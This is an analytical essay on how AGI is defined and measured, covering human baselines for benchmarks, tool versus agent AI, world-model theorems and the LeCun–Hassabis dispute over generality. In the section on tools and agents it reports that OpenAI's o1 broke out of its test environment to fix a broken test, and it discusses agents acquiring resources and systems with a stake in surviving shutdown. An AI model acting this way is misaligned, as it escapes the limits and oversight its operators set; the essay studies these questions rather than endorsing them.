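Benchmark designers often claim to measure human ability without testing any humans. Ying and colleagues took 30 questions from each of nine benchmarks on subjects such as irony, moral judgement and what other people believe, and put them to 117 people. On average, people agreed with the official answer 69.7 per cent of the time. On one benchmark, which asks whether a remark is supportive, they agreed only 45 per cent of the time, less than the 50 per cent expected by chance. That benchmark labels "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" unsupportive, but participants gave it an average of 69 on a scale where 100 means definitely supportive.

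A machine with a perfect score on that benchmark would disagree with most people. Ying and colleagues therefore want benchmarks built on real human answers, including how widely they vary and how confident people are in them. Their advice is meant for claims that a machine is human-like, and they concede that some applications, such as forecasting the weather and predicting protein structures, don't need human-likeness. But anyone who claims that a machine has reached human level also needs to know how people do on the test.

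A test that works for people can still mislead when a machine takes it. In the Sally-Anne test, which psychologists use with young children, Sally hides a marble and leaves, and Anne moves it. The child has to say where Sally will look. Ying and colleagues point out that language models have probably read the story and its answer many times. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the broader question of whether the adapted human tests behind Hendrycks's score measure the same ability in a machine, and evidence that the tests work on people can't answer it.

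### Has human-level intelligence arrived?

In February 2026 the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues argued in a *Nature* comment that AI already has human-level general intelligence. They cited the range of tasks language models can do, from passing as human in conversation to solving competition mathematics. They saw no reason to require a machine to be perfect or able to do everything, since no person is good at everything. They also rejected the requirement that a machine resemble a human mind.

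Four months earlier, Hendrycks and colleagues had put GPT-5 at 57 per cent. The two groups disagree more about which gaps matter than about what models can do. A person with severe amnesia can still be intelligent, which supports Chen's group if the question is whether a system has intelligence at all. An insurer choosing a claims assessor has more reason to follow Hendrycks's group. Tests of whole jobs would be more useful to the insurer than either approach. Time horizons, which measure tasks by how long skilled people take to do them, are a step in that direction.

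### Should AGI be a goal?

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that AI researchers should stop treating AGI as the field's guiding goal. They worry about what they call "generality debt", which builds up when developers promise a tool for everything and put off deciding what it is for. They also object to treating the choice of which abilities to aim for as purely technical, because it involves judgements about what is worth having. Commercial incentives can determine that choice instead. They cite a report that OpenAI and Microsoft privately agreed to count AGI as achieved only when OpenAI's systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits, although OpenAI's public definition doesn't include profit. They also doubt that ARC helps much, since it gives companies another leaderboard to compete on.

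Blili-Hamelin and colleagues don't rule out that better definitions could fix these problems, and they credit one attempt, by Morris and colleagues, with separating disputes about goals, predictions and risks. But they think any single goal for the whole field would crowd out other worthwhile ones, and that the words "general" and "intelligence" attract hype however carefully researchers define them. They recommend many specific goals, chosen with help from the people the technology will affect. If the field must have one overall aim, they suggest benefiting human beings.

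Their argument is stronger against AGI as a goal than against human ability as a measure. A hospital can check whether a program reads scans as well as its radiologists without wanting the program to do anything else. In practice the two are hard to separate, because companies train their models to do well on whatever measures the public watches. Hendrycks, who helped produce the 57 per cent score, had already expressed a similar doubt. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which he wrote with two others, called the term AGI "not very useful" and advised governments to track specific dangerous abilities instead, such as carrying out cyberattacks.

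### The Turing trap

The economist Erik Brynjolfsson raised a different objection in his 2022 essay *The Turing Trap*. He argued that developers who aim to imitate human workers favour machines that replace people over machines that let people do new things. Replacing workers weakens their bargaining power and shifts income and influence to the machines' owners. This becomes a trap because people who have lost that influence are poorly placed to change course.

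A simple bargaining model shows how this affects wages. Suppose a tax adviser and her employer split equally whatever they gain from working together:

wage = outside pay + ½ × (value with her − value without her − outside pay).

Suppose an employee's work is worth $600 a day to her firm, she could earn $300 elsewhere, and the firm would get nothing from her clients without her. If they split the gain from her employment equally, her wage is 300 + ½ × (600 − 0 − 300) = $450. Then the firm becomes able to buy software that does the same work for $100 a day. It would now make $500 without her, so employing her adds only $100, less than she could earn elsewhere. She leaves or takes a large pay cut, and if other firms buy the software, her outside pay falls too.

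Suppose instead that the software, at the same price, does nothing by itself but lets her do work worth $900. After the firm pays for the software, the value with her is $800, and the value without her is still zero. Her wage rises to 300 + ½ × (800 − 0 − 300) = $550. The firm also does better, but only if it employs her.

Brynjolfsson thinks the incentives favour replacing workers too strongly. Researchers find matching humans an inspiring target, companies can profit by cutting their wage bills, and American tax law treats income from capital more favourably than income from work. But software that extends workers' abilities can also eliminate jobs. If software lets each adviser serve twice as many clients and the number of clients stays the same, firms will need half as many advisers. Replacing people at one task can also raise the value of the tasks they still do.

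Defenders of human ability as a yardstick can reply that measuring a machine against a worker doesn't oblige anyone to replace the worker. Brynjolfsson himself is a co-author of *A Definition of AGI*, which says that its score doesn't directly predict automation. Still, a test that compares a machine alone with a person alone tends to reward replacement. Testers could also measure what the two do together. If the adviser completes six tax returns a day, the software eight, and the pair eleven, the usual comparison shows only that the software beats the adviser. Reporting the pair's output would show that the firm loses three returns a day by dismissing her, although it might still do so if they are worth less than her wage.

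## The case that powerful systems will be agents that model themselves

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, considered what powerful AI should be allowed to do without asking a person. He criticised the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, for neglecting the difference between a tool and an agent. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints his main example, Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he could but has no "utility" of its own to maximise.

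In Karnofsky's definition, tools and agents both start by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given the available data. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool explains the calculation to a person, including likely side effects and other actions that scored well. *Tools versus agents* gives the example of an AI that is asked to prevent human suffering and produces two plans, one to kill everybody and one to cure all diseases. An agent would carry out whichever scored higher, while a tool's user could read both and choose the cure. Karnofsky thought that programmers could separate calculating from acting in nearly all existing software, and that people should expect the same of AGI.

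The user of a tool AI has to notice what is wrong with a plan, and a summary of the plan may leave out the most important side effect. But the main argument against tools is that they won't be able to compete with agents.

### People as slow links

Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay from 2016, argues that agents will win partly because people slow everything down. He relies on Amdahl's law, which limits how much a process gains when only part of it speeds up. If a person accounts for a share h of the time and the rest becomes k times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

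1 ÷ (h + (1 − h)/k).

The faster a firm's software gets, the greater the proportional speedup from removing the people who work alongside it. Suppose an insurance claim takes an hour of software time and an hour of a reviewer's time. Removing the reviewer would halve the total. If the software becomes ten times faster, the whole process becomes only 1.8 times faster, and no improvement to the software alone could more than double the original speed. Removing the reviewer would then cut the time from 66 minutes to 6.

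People can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", players compete with the help of programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, the program did most of the playing and the person picked from its suggestions. By about 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as a misclick, and the human role has since shrunk largely to preparing openings.

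Trading firms have already taken people out of individual trades. The danger became obvious in 2012, when faulty software at Knight Capital lost over $400 million in under an hour. But people can set a trading program's strategy, budget and loss limit the night before, and the program can run at full speed within them. Amdahl's law gives firms much more reason to remove people from fast, repeated decisions than from the rare decisions about what the program is for.

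### Choosing what to compute, read and test

Gwern also expects agents to be more intelligent than tools, because choosing what to compute, read or test is a kind of action. Suppose an engineer wants to find, to the nearest degree, the temperature between 0 and 1,024°C at which an alloy fails. A program that learns from tests at random temperatures needs on the order of a thousand of them. A program that chooses each temperature can start at 512°C, rule out half the range, and repeat. It needs ten tests, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

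Similar choices come up throughout machine learning. A network can spend longer on the hard parts of a problem, and a training program can select the examples the network will learn most from. AlphaGo began by predicting moves in records of human Go games, then became superhuman by playing against itself, which let it explore positions the records didn't contain.

Gwern adds a proof he calls trivial. An agent can always limit itself to answering questions, so the best agent must do at least as well as the best tool, provided it has enough data to learn when acting helps. This is correct for his sense of "agent", but that sense is so broad that it includes systems that choose actions well without having goals that outlast the task. The alloy program qualifies because it picks the next temperature, but it has no goal that would lead it to acquire more furnaces or keep running after the tenth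 test.

More recent versions of the argument put more weight on training. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, argues that AIs tend to become more driven as developers train them to be more effective, and that companies are making them more agent-like anyway because customers want it. One of its examples is o1, an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test. The model showed initiative in pursuing a goal that the test had set, so the incident is better evidence that training produces resourceful planners than that it produces models with lasting goals of their own.

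### Ngo's objections to services

Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, accepts much of Drexler's picture. He expects services to replace people at most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone builds a single system that outperforms people at nearly everything. His doubts are about what happens afterwards, because he thinks powerful services are hard to make safe individually and weaker ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

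One obstacle is that many tasks don't divide cleanly. To write his comments, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind. It came from conversations, essays and wide background knowledge, and it kept changing as he wrote. He couldn't see how one service could hold that understanding while another did the writing. Developers could let the parts learn how to divide the work, and Ngo expects this to perform better. But then people might not know what each part was doing, and Drexler's approach requires every service to have a known task.

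Different jobs also draw on many of the same abilities. If services for law, medicine and engineering all need to read, plan and understand people, it is more efficient to train those abilities once. Ngo thinks that a system that combined them and learned new tasks as quickly as people do would no longer be a service. The general-purpose language models built since then are evidence for his point about shared abilities. But Drexler later replied that one model can fill many separate roles, so the question of goals remains open.

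The services also need someone or something to assign their work. Ngo argues that an overseer service able to combine the others for any task would need broad knowledge of the world, and probably very long training episodes in which to carry out and monitor complex plans. If it were goal-directed, it could use all the other services to pursue its goals. Firms would have a reason to build one, because they gain nothing by paying a chief executive who can't improve on the software's strategy. The owners might then tell the combined system to maximise shareholder value. Ngo reports that Drexler agrees this would be dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats.

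Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles* (2020) divides agency into six abilities. Self-awareness here means understanding that one is part of the world and that one's behaviour affects it. Planning means considering many possible sequences of actions, including long ones. A system is coherent if its parts work together to carry out the plan it judges best. The other three are consequentialism (judging plans by their outcomes), scale (giving weight to distant and long-delayed effects) and flexibility (adapting plans as circumstances change). A system can have some of these abilities without the others. A chess program, for example, plans and compares outcomes but gives no weight to anything beyond the board.

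Ngo expects general learners to overtake collections of narrow ones on jobs where experience is scarce. A developer can train a system on millions of medical scans, but cannot let a trainee chief executive run a million companies for ten years each. A system for that job has to apply what it learned elsewhere, as people do when they run companies with brains that evolved for a very different life. Yet he doesn't think intelligence automatically brings agency. He can imagine language models that answer questions no human can answer while lacking all six abilities, and he expects agency to develop only if training selects for it. On this view, developers have some control over the outcome, although they may have commercial reasons to train agents.

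### A theorem about world models

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that any agent that reliably achieves a sufficiently varied set of multi-step goals must have learned to predict its environment, whether or not its designers intended it to. Some researchers hoped to avoid building world models by training agents to react well in many situations, but any general agent trained this way would still have learned one.

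The environment in the theorem has a finite number of states, and the agent can see which one it is in and can eventually get from any state to any other. Each action in each state leads to a particular next state with a fixed probability P. A goal is a sequence of up to n steps, or a choice between several such sequences. The agent counts as competent if its chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Anyone who can give the agent different goals and watch what it does can then estimate every P with an error of at most

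√(2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

If P is 0.7, δ is 0.1 and the agent can handle goals of 101 steps, the estimate is within about 0.07 of the true value. If the agent can handle goals about a hundred times as long, the estimate is within about 0.007.

In the proof, an observer offers the agent a series of bets. For example, suppose the agent is a robot and its world contains only a door that is either shut or open. Pulling the open door always shuts it. Pushing the shut door opens it with a probability of 0.7, but the observer doesn't know this probability. The robot will push the shut door ten times, closing it again after each success. The observer lets it choose between two goals, that the door opens at most k times or that it opens more than k times. At the start, the robot shows a red light if it chooses the first goal and a green light if it chooses the second. The observer then repeats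 the offer with other values of k.

When k is 6, a competent robot shows green, because the chance of more than six openings is about 65 per cent. When k is 7, it shows red, because the chance of at most seven openings is about 62 per cent. Because the robot switches to red at 7, the observer can work out that the door opens with a probability between about 0.65 and 0.74. With 100 pushes, the robot switches at 70, which narrows the range to between 0.694 and 0.704. The observer learns this just by watching the lights, so the robot's choices must contain information about how the door behaves.

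The theorem depends on the length of the goals. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent pursuing only immediate results needs no world model, because it can choose the best action without knowing how likely that action is to work. They then tested the method in a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the method still recovered accurate models on average. The error fell as the agents mastered longer goals.

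*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose partly at random and to environments they can't fully observe. But an agent whose goals concern only what it observes may not need to know the underlying world. The result might also fail if agents had to be fast as well as successful, which is important because most paid work has deadlines.

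The theorem is a good reason to expect world models in capable agents, but we can infer little else about those agents from it. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that it proves the agent has the information, not that the agent uses it to plan. The agent in the proof also pursues whatever goal someone gives it, much as one of Drexler's services would. It only has to know about its environment. The robot could predict the door perfectly without any information about its own battery or any interest in its own survival.

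### From a world model to a self-model

A planner can make better decisions by modelling itself when the outcome depends on its own traits as well as on the world. Suppose a program can either translate a contract itself or send it to a human, who charges $40 and makes no serious mistakes. Half the contracts are familiar and half are unfamiliar, and a serious mistake costs $500. The program makes a serious mistake in 5 per cent of familiar contracts, an expected loss of $25 each, and in 20 per cent of unfamiliar ones, an expected loss of $100 each. If its self-model includes only its average error rate, its expected loss is $62.50 per contract, so it sends them all to the human. If its self-model includes the error rate for each kind, it sends only the unfamiliar contracts, and the average cost falls from $40 to $32.50.

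A planner's own future choices also affect which plan is best. A chess program might have to choose between a simple position that it wins 60 per cent of the time and another that it wins only by finding ten precise moves in a row. If it will be short of time and has a 90 per cent chance of finding each move, it wins the second position only about 35 per cent of the time (0.9¹⁰). A program that assumes it will play perfectly chooses the second position and wins less often. Similarly, an agent that can keep only the last hundred pages of its record does better if it predicts that it will lose the customer's instructions and copies them out first.

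Even Google Maps, Karnofsky's example of a tool, may need some information about itself. Gwern points out that it changes the traffic it predicts, because drivers follow its directions. If it sends a thousand cars down an empty side street, the street fills up, and a forecast that ignores those directions will be wrong. *Tools want to become agents* describes someone asking an AI for the best plan that uses its controller's resources. The AI is one of those resources, and perhaps the most effective. A hospital that asks how to cut waiting times might therefore get a plan that puts the planning software in charge of bookings, and the software would need to estimate how well it could do that job.

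The theorem of Richens and colleagues supports only a small part of the case for self-models. It implies that a robot must encode how its battery drains if the battery is part of the environment and the robot's goals depend on the charge. But the theorem assumes fixed probabilities, so it does not cover a system that changes its own error rate as it learns. The wider case therefore rests on examples like these, and how much a self-model helps will vary from job to job.

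The self-models in these examples are small. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) says that a world model needs to capture only the properties that matter for its purpose, and the same is true of a self-model. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) lists the self-model as one of seven components of an agent's world model. This component covers the agent's capabilities, the limits of its knowledge and its uncertainty. The paper calls it "fragmentary" in current agents and suggests that developers could write it out as a register of capabilities that they could inspect. The contract program could use such a register without any information about its own survival.

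To have a stake in its own future, a system needs a self-model and a lasting goal, such as the one a program in charge of the whole Moon project would have. The contract program has no such goal, so even if it predicts that someone will switch it off tonight, it has no reason to translate this afternoon's contract differently.

### Drexler's answers

Drexler can accept most of these mechanisms and still deny that they lead to agents with lasting goals. His first answer is that a system's task can be bounded. His translation program could model its own errors in detail, and its work would still end once it had translated the text.

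Another answer is that people can keep making the most important decisions without slowing a project much, though this becomes less true as the software improves. If managers spend four weeks of a five-year project on its main decisions, skipping those weeks would shorten the project by only about 1.5 per cent. But if software cuts the other 256 weeks of work to ten, the same four weeks make up 29 per cent of the project, and a rival that skips them will finish well ahead.

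Drexler's separation of learning from action answers much of Gwern's argument about intelligence. A developer can let a program choose its own experiments in a laboratory or simulator, then freeze the trained program and sell it as a service. AlphaGo's self-play, for example, took place inside a simulated game. The separation is harder to maintain when the job is an investigation. A program studying a new disease has to choose each test based on earlier results, which nobody could have collected in advance. Its owners can still limit it to one disease and a fixed budget.

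Ngo suspects that Drexler would also build the overseer out of bounded services. If so, their disagreement is about how well such an overseer would compete with one that developers train as a whole. Researchers could help settle this by giving the same project, model and budget to a single agent and to a set of services with fixed roles, and comparing the results.

Several other premises are empirical too. Keeping humans in control has to be a large enough competitive disadvantage to outweigh regulation, liability and the fear of rare disasters, which Gwern accepts could all slow the adoption of agents. Real systems have to approach the competence that the world-model theorem assumes. Self-prediction also has to be worth the expense. Information about its error rates saves the contract program $7.50 per contract, so the program would lose money if measuring them cost $10 per contract.

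The forecast that powerful systems will have interests of their own also depends on whether training on long projects produces goals that outlast those projects. Neither Gwern's proof nor the theorem gives any reason to think it will. To test this, researchers would have to give a system a series of unrelated projects, with chances to gain resources that are useless for the current project, and see whether it takes them.

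## Is human intelligence general?

How well human ability serves as a template or yardstick for general AI depends partly on how general that ability is. In December 2025, Yann LeCun, who was then leaving Meta, said on *EP20* of The Information Bottleneck podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he argued that people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, but that humans are highly specialised and their apparent generality is "simply an illusion". He gave the example of chess, which he thinks people play badly because they cannot explore or remember enough possible continuations.

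Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He granted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the problems it learns from. But he described the brain as an approximate Turing machine, which could in theory learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He also found it amazing that people had invented chess, science and the 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

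Benzinga's *Elon Musk Backs Demis Hassabis In Dispute With Meta's Yann LeCun* reports that LeCun answered by calling the disagreement largely semantic and objecting to the use of "general" to mean "human-level". He accepted that a brain can in theory compute anything, but said it does most computations very inefficiently and can represent only a tiny fraction of all possible functions.

Hassabis and LeCun agreed more about the AI of the time. Fortune (2026) reports that at Davos in January both said current language models are not a path to human-level intelligence. The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* reports that by May Hassabis thought AGI was possible within five years. It also reports LeCun's view that language models aren't intelligent, because intelligence is demonstrated by solving new problems without prior training.

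### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

LeCun made his case at length in February 2026 with three colleagues, including Ravid Shwartz-Ziv, a host of the podcast. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, defend five positions:

1. Human intelligence is not general in any meaningful way.
2. An AI can be extremely useful without being general.
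3. Neither companies nor academics agree on what AGI means.
4. The existing definitions are inadequate.
5. The field should aim for Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), and the likeliest route is through world models and self-supervised learning, in which a system learns from the structure of unlabelled data.

They reject two reasons for calling people general. The first is that an educated adult can do many kinds of things, such as planning a journey and threading a needle. They reply that this list seems general only because humans drew it up. The second is that a person can specialise in almost anything, from medicine to plumbing. Their counterexample is Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the greatest chess player of all time. They conclude that he is good at chess only by human standards, and that humans in general are bad at it, because programs that play far better are not especially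 hard to write.

The Carlsen example shows that the best human performance can be far below what is possible, but it shows little about how broad human intelligence is. The program that beats him can only play chess, whereas he also learned to talk, read and cross a road. Goldfeder and colleagues say that people adapt superbly to the tasks they evolved to address, but can't adapt to many others "at a high level". Nothing in prehistoric life much resembled chess, so Carlsen is evidence that people can learn to do other tasks well, unless a high level means the level of a machine.

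Goldfeder and colleagues then argue that a useful definition of AI's goal must be feasible and consistent (anything it calls general must really be general), and must let researchers measure progress towards the goal. They find that the well-known definitions all fail at least one of these conditions.

| Definition of AGI or intelligence | Condition it fails, according to Goldfeder and colleagues | Their reason |
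|---|---|---|
| Matching a well-educated adult's mental abilities (Hendrycks) | Consistency | Those abilities are not general |
| Efficiency at acquiring new skills (Chollet) | Consistency | Chollet himself calls human intelligence general only in a limited sense |
| Achieving goals in a wide range of environments (Legg and Hutter) | Feasibility | No finite system can do well in every computable environment |
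| Outperforming humans at most economically valuable work (OpenAI) | Measurability | The list of tasks to test keeps growing |

An SAI could learn to outperform humans at any task they can do, and could learn useful tasks they can't. It is measured by how quickly it acquires new skills. A system that takes a week to become a competent radiologist would therefore rank above one that takes a year, even if the slower one already knows more professions.

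Speed of learning is a sensible measure, but a less simple one than Goldfeder and colleagues suggest. Suppose one system learns to read a new type of scan from 1,000 examples in an hour, and another needs only ten examples but takes ten hours. The first is faster if speed is measured in time, and the second if it is measured in examples. A system may also learn quickly because its developers had already trained it on nearly identical scans, which Chollet's definition takes into account. Testers would still have to choose the tasks, and Goldfeder and colleagues leave open how to decide which are useful. SAI therefore only partly avoids the measurement problem they find in OpenAI's definition.

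### No free lunch

A mathematical argument against generality relies on the No Free Lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s. In one version, learners sort things into two classes. If every possible way of sorting them is equally likely to be correct, every learner is right about unseen cases half the time on average.

Suppose a learner is told whether mushrooms A and B are edible or poisonous, and has to guess the label of a third mushroom, C. There are 2³ = 8 possible ways to label the three mushrooms. If A and B are both edible, two of the eight fit, one in which C is edible and one in which it is poisonous, so either guess is right in one case and wrong in the other. The same is true for the other three pairs of labels that A and B might have. A careful learner is therefore right in four of the eight cases, and so is one that always expects the opposite of what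 it has just seen.

The number of possible functions also grows extremely fast. With n yes-or-no features, there are 2ⁿ different items to label and

2^(2ⁿ)

ways to label them. Three features give 256 ways, five give about 4.3 billion, and ten give about 10³⁰⁸. This supports LeCun's remark about the tiny fraction of functions that a brain can represent. A black-and-white picture of eight pixels by eight has 64 features, so there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ such pictures. If a brain could store 10¹⁵ bits, it could represent at most 2^(10¹⁵) of the 2^(1.8 × 10¹⁹) ways of sorting them into two classes.

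But a computer with a thousand times as much memory could also represent only a negligible fraction. This counting argument rules out generality for every finite system, so it can't show that humans are unusually specialised. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) sets a similarly demanding standard. It argues that humans are not general, since their competence varies with the kind of task, but no machine performs equally well on every kind of task either.

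Nearly all the functions that a brain can't represent are also useless to it. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, explain this using Kolmogorov complexity, the length K of the shortest program that produces some data. For a random string of N bits, the chance that a program could shorten it by at least k bits is

P(K ≤ N − k) ≤ 2^(1−k).

The chance of compressing random labels by even 100 bits is less than one in 10²⁹. But when Goldblum and colleagues used neural networks to compress the labels in collections of photographs and tables, they saved enough space to reject, with extremely high confidence, the idea that the labels were random. The theorem gives equal weight to every possible set of labels, so its average consists almost entirely of patternless problems that no learner could solve.

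The result for the mushrooms changes if the world has real structure. Suppose that mushrooms growing together are often of one species, so that "all edible" and "all poisonous" each have a probability of one quarter, and the other six sets of labels share the remaining half equally. A learner that expects C to match A and B whenever they agree is now right two-thirds of the time overall, while the perverse learner is right only one-third of the time.

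Goldblum and colleagues found that one bias, a preference for simple patterns, helps in many fields, so a learner may not need a different bias for each. They rearranged tables of data on subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays into images, and gave them to convolutional networks designed for photographs. The networks learned patterns that held for new cases, although the tables had no spatial structure. GPT-3 also gave much higher probabilities to number sequences that short formulas could generate, and even untrained language models showed a preference for simplicity. The experiments tested only machines, but they show that a finite learner can be useful in many fields without being equally good at every conceivable problem.

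### Weighting simple environments more

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter built a preference for simplicity into their 2007 definition of universal intelligence, the idea that Hassabis accused LeCun of confusing with general intelligence. They scored an agent π by

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum covers every computable environment μ that gives the agent observations and rewards. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect there, on a scale from 0 to 1, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about one in a million, so success in the first counts 1,024 times as much.

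Goldfeder and colleagues reject this definition as infeasible because no finite system could do well in all these environments, and they cite No Free Lunch against any goal that covers everything computable. The version of the theorem worked through above doesn't apply, because the weights are unequal. An agent also doesn't need to do well everywhere to score highly, since a few simple environments carry most of the weight. A better objection is that nobody can calculate the score exactly, because, like Chollet's measure, it depends on the lengths of shortest programs. K also varies with the programming language. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that they would have to overcome practical problems before their definition could become a test.

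### Brains as Turing machines

Hassabis's own argument for generality relies on a different idealisation. A Turing machine is an imaginary device that follows a fixed table of rules to read and write symbols on an endless tape. Turing showed in 1936 that one such machine can carry out any computation that any other can, if its tape contains a description of the other machine. A patient person with a pencil and unlimited paper can follow the rules too, and in that sense can compute anything a computer can.

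Goldfeder and colleagues reply to Hassabis that even if the brain is approximately a Turing machine, people can handle only "a tiny sliver of possible problems" with limited time, memory and attention. A processor can carry out a billion simple steps in about a second. A person working at one step per second, without sleeping or making a mistake, would take almost 32 years. The small size of working memory is as much of a problem.

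Carrying out a computation is also different from learning it. A person can follow written instructions for decrypting a message without any chance of working out the method from examples. Where labels follow no pattern, a learner has to see every case, and seeing all the small black-and-white pictures at one per second would take more than 500 billion years. A 1980s home computer is a Turing machine too, apart from its limited memory, but nobody calls it generally intelligent.

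Hassabis's point about chess and aeroplanes is therefore better evidence than his point about Turing machines. People have learned to read, do algebra and fly aircraft with much the same brains their ancestors used for foraging. Much of this depends on writing, teaching and specialised tools, as one would expect from Griffiths's account of human limits, so it may be stronger evidence for the breadth of human societies than for the breadth of one person's intelligence. But no other animal has made much use of such aids, and the ability to benefit from them is part of human intelligence.

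### How much of the dispute is verbal

Hassabis and LeCun agree that finite systems specialise and that a brain could compute anything in theory but not in practice. Hassabis calls such a system general because of the range of things it can learn, while LeCun doesn't call it general, because the range of things it can't learn is much larger.

LeCun and his colleagues propose a goal that is itself very broad. An SAI could learn to beat humans at every human task and to do other useful tasks as well, which is more than most definitions of AGI require. Such a system would also be AGI as Hassabis uses the term, once it had spent the time to learn the tasks. The emphasis on learning predates their proposal. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* points out that older accounts of general intelligence, including Legg and Hutter's, stressed adapting to new situations over doing well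 on a fixed list of tasks.

Goldfeder and colleagues expect this objection and reply that words matter when they define the goal of a whole field. Researchers who believe that humans are general may try to imitate them, and so aim too low. That is a reasonable concern about imitation, but a researcher can call humans general and still want machines to do better.

They also expect an adaptable system to consist of many different models. This makes its parts specialised but not necessarily the whole, much as Drexler's pool of services could take on any task by developing a new service. Choosing among specialists is also easier than it sounds. Goldblum and colleagues found that a program can try many learning methods on data held back from training and keep the best with little risk of being misled by luck. A standard bound on the gap between a method's error rate in that trial and its true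 error rate is

√((ln M + ln(1/δ)) ÷ 2n),

where M is the number of methods tried, n is the number of held-back cases, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. With 10,000 cases and a δ of 0.05, the gap is at most 2.2 percentage points for a thousand methods and 2.9 for a million. A customer who uses such a program has a general learner, whatever it contains.

### Specialists against generalists

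Goldfeder and colleagues argue that specialised systems perform better because a system that divides its limited resources among more tasks has less for each. Training on one task can also make a system worse at another, which researchers call negative transfer. They cite ecologists who find a similar trade-off in organisms, where a generalist species is seldom the best adapted to any one environment. They therefore favour separate AI systems for tasks as different as folding proteins and folding laundry.

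AlphaFold is their best example. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules, and DeepMind built AlphaFold to predict the shape into which the chain folds. In a 2020 contest whose organisers kept the true shapes secret, its second version had a median accuracy score of about 92 out of 100, far ahead of its rivals. Its designers used knowledge that matters little outside biology. For example, the network compares related proteins from different species, because two parts of a chain that tend to change together over evolution are often in contact.

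Competition mathematics is evidence on the other side. In 2024 DeepMind tested two specialised systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, on the problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Experts first translated the problems into a formal language. The systems then solved four of the six, taking up to three days on some. A year later, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported that a language model had solved five of the six problems in ordinary language within the contest's time limit. Neither model was limited to mathematics, and OpenAI described its model as a general-purpose reasoner. Google had given its model extra training on mathematics, so its result is weaker evidence of generality.

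Whether a specialist wins probably depends on how much one task teaches about another. Suppose there are ten tasks, and a specialist in one of them has 100 units of training. A general system with the same 100 units can spend only ten on each task. If a share s of what it learns from the other nine is useful for this one, its training is worth

10 + 90s

units. It can't beat the specialist, because s is at most 1. But a developer who can sell one system to the customers of all ten specialists can afford 1,000 units, which makes its training worth 100 + 900s for each task. If s is 0.1, that comes to 190, and the generalist wins. If s is −0.05 because of negative transfer, it comes to 55, and the specialist wins. Software, proofs and textbooks plausibly have a lot to teach about olympiad problems, but most written text has little to teach about the shape of a protein.

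Goldfeder and colleagues allow that a general system might match a specialist if it "internally recovers specialization". Some language models do something like this by sending each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. But if any successful generalist counts as a set of specialists, no result could refute their claim. The more useful question for a hospital or laboratory is whether to buy one system or ten, and the answer depends on the job.

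They point out that their argument is compatible with Sutton's bitter lesson. Future designers may need to know less about proteins to build a system that predicts how they fold, but still get the best results by training it only on proteins. Similarly, DeepMind's AlphaZero used one general learning method to produce superhuman players of chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), but trained a separate network for each game.

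### Do errors compound?

Goldfeder and colleagues also doubt that language models can become broadly capable, because their errors "diverge exponentially with prediction length". LeCun has given the argument in talks as a formula. If a model has a chance e of making an error at each token, the chance that an answer of n tokens contains no error is

(1 − e)ⁿ.

If each token independently has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance that all the tokens in a 100-token answer are right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. For 1,000 tokens it is about 0.004 per cent, so on this reasoning a model would almost never write a long proof correctly.

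The formula assumes that the chance of an error is the same at every step, whatever happened before, and that one error ruins the answer for good. Error correction breaks the second assumption. Suppose that a model goes off track with a probability of 0.01 at each step, but that whenever it is off track it has a probability r of 0.2 of noticing and returning. In the long run, the share of steps on which it is on track is

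r ÷ (r + e) = 0.2 ÷ 0.21,

or about 95 per cent, and this doesn't fall as the answer gets longer. A model that writes "that can't be right" and goes back to an earlier line is doing something like this.

Outside checks also help. If each 100-token attempt at a proof has a 37 per cent chance of being right, the attempts are independent, and a program can recognise a correct one, five attempts give about a 90 per cent chance of success. The olympiad results are hard to explain without some such correction or an error rate far below 1 per cent per token. With a 1 per cent error rate and no correction, a 2,000-token proof would be right about once in 500 million attempts.

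The argument still has some force when a mistake is permanent or goes unnoticed. An agent that deletes a customer's only records can't restore them by reconsidering, and a model that misreads a contract on page one may base 20 pages of consistent advice on that error. This is a reason to give such systems backups and independent checks. The same reasoning applies to people, who also make long chains of decisions and depend on noticing their mistakes.

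### Evidence that would settle it

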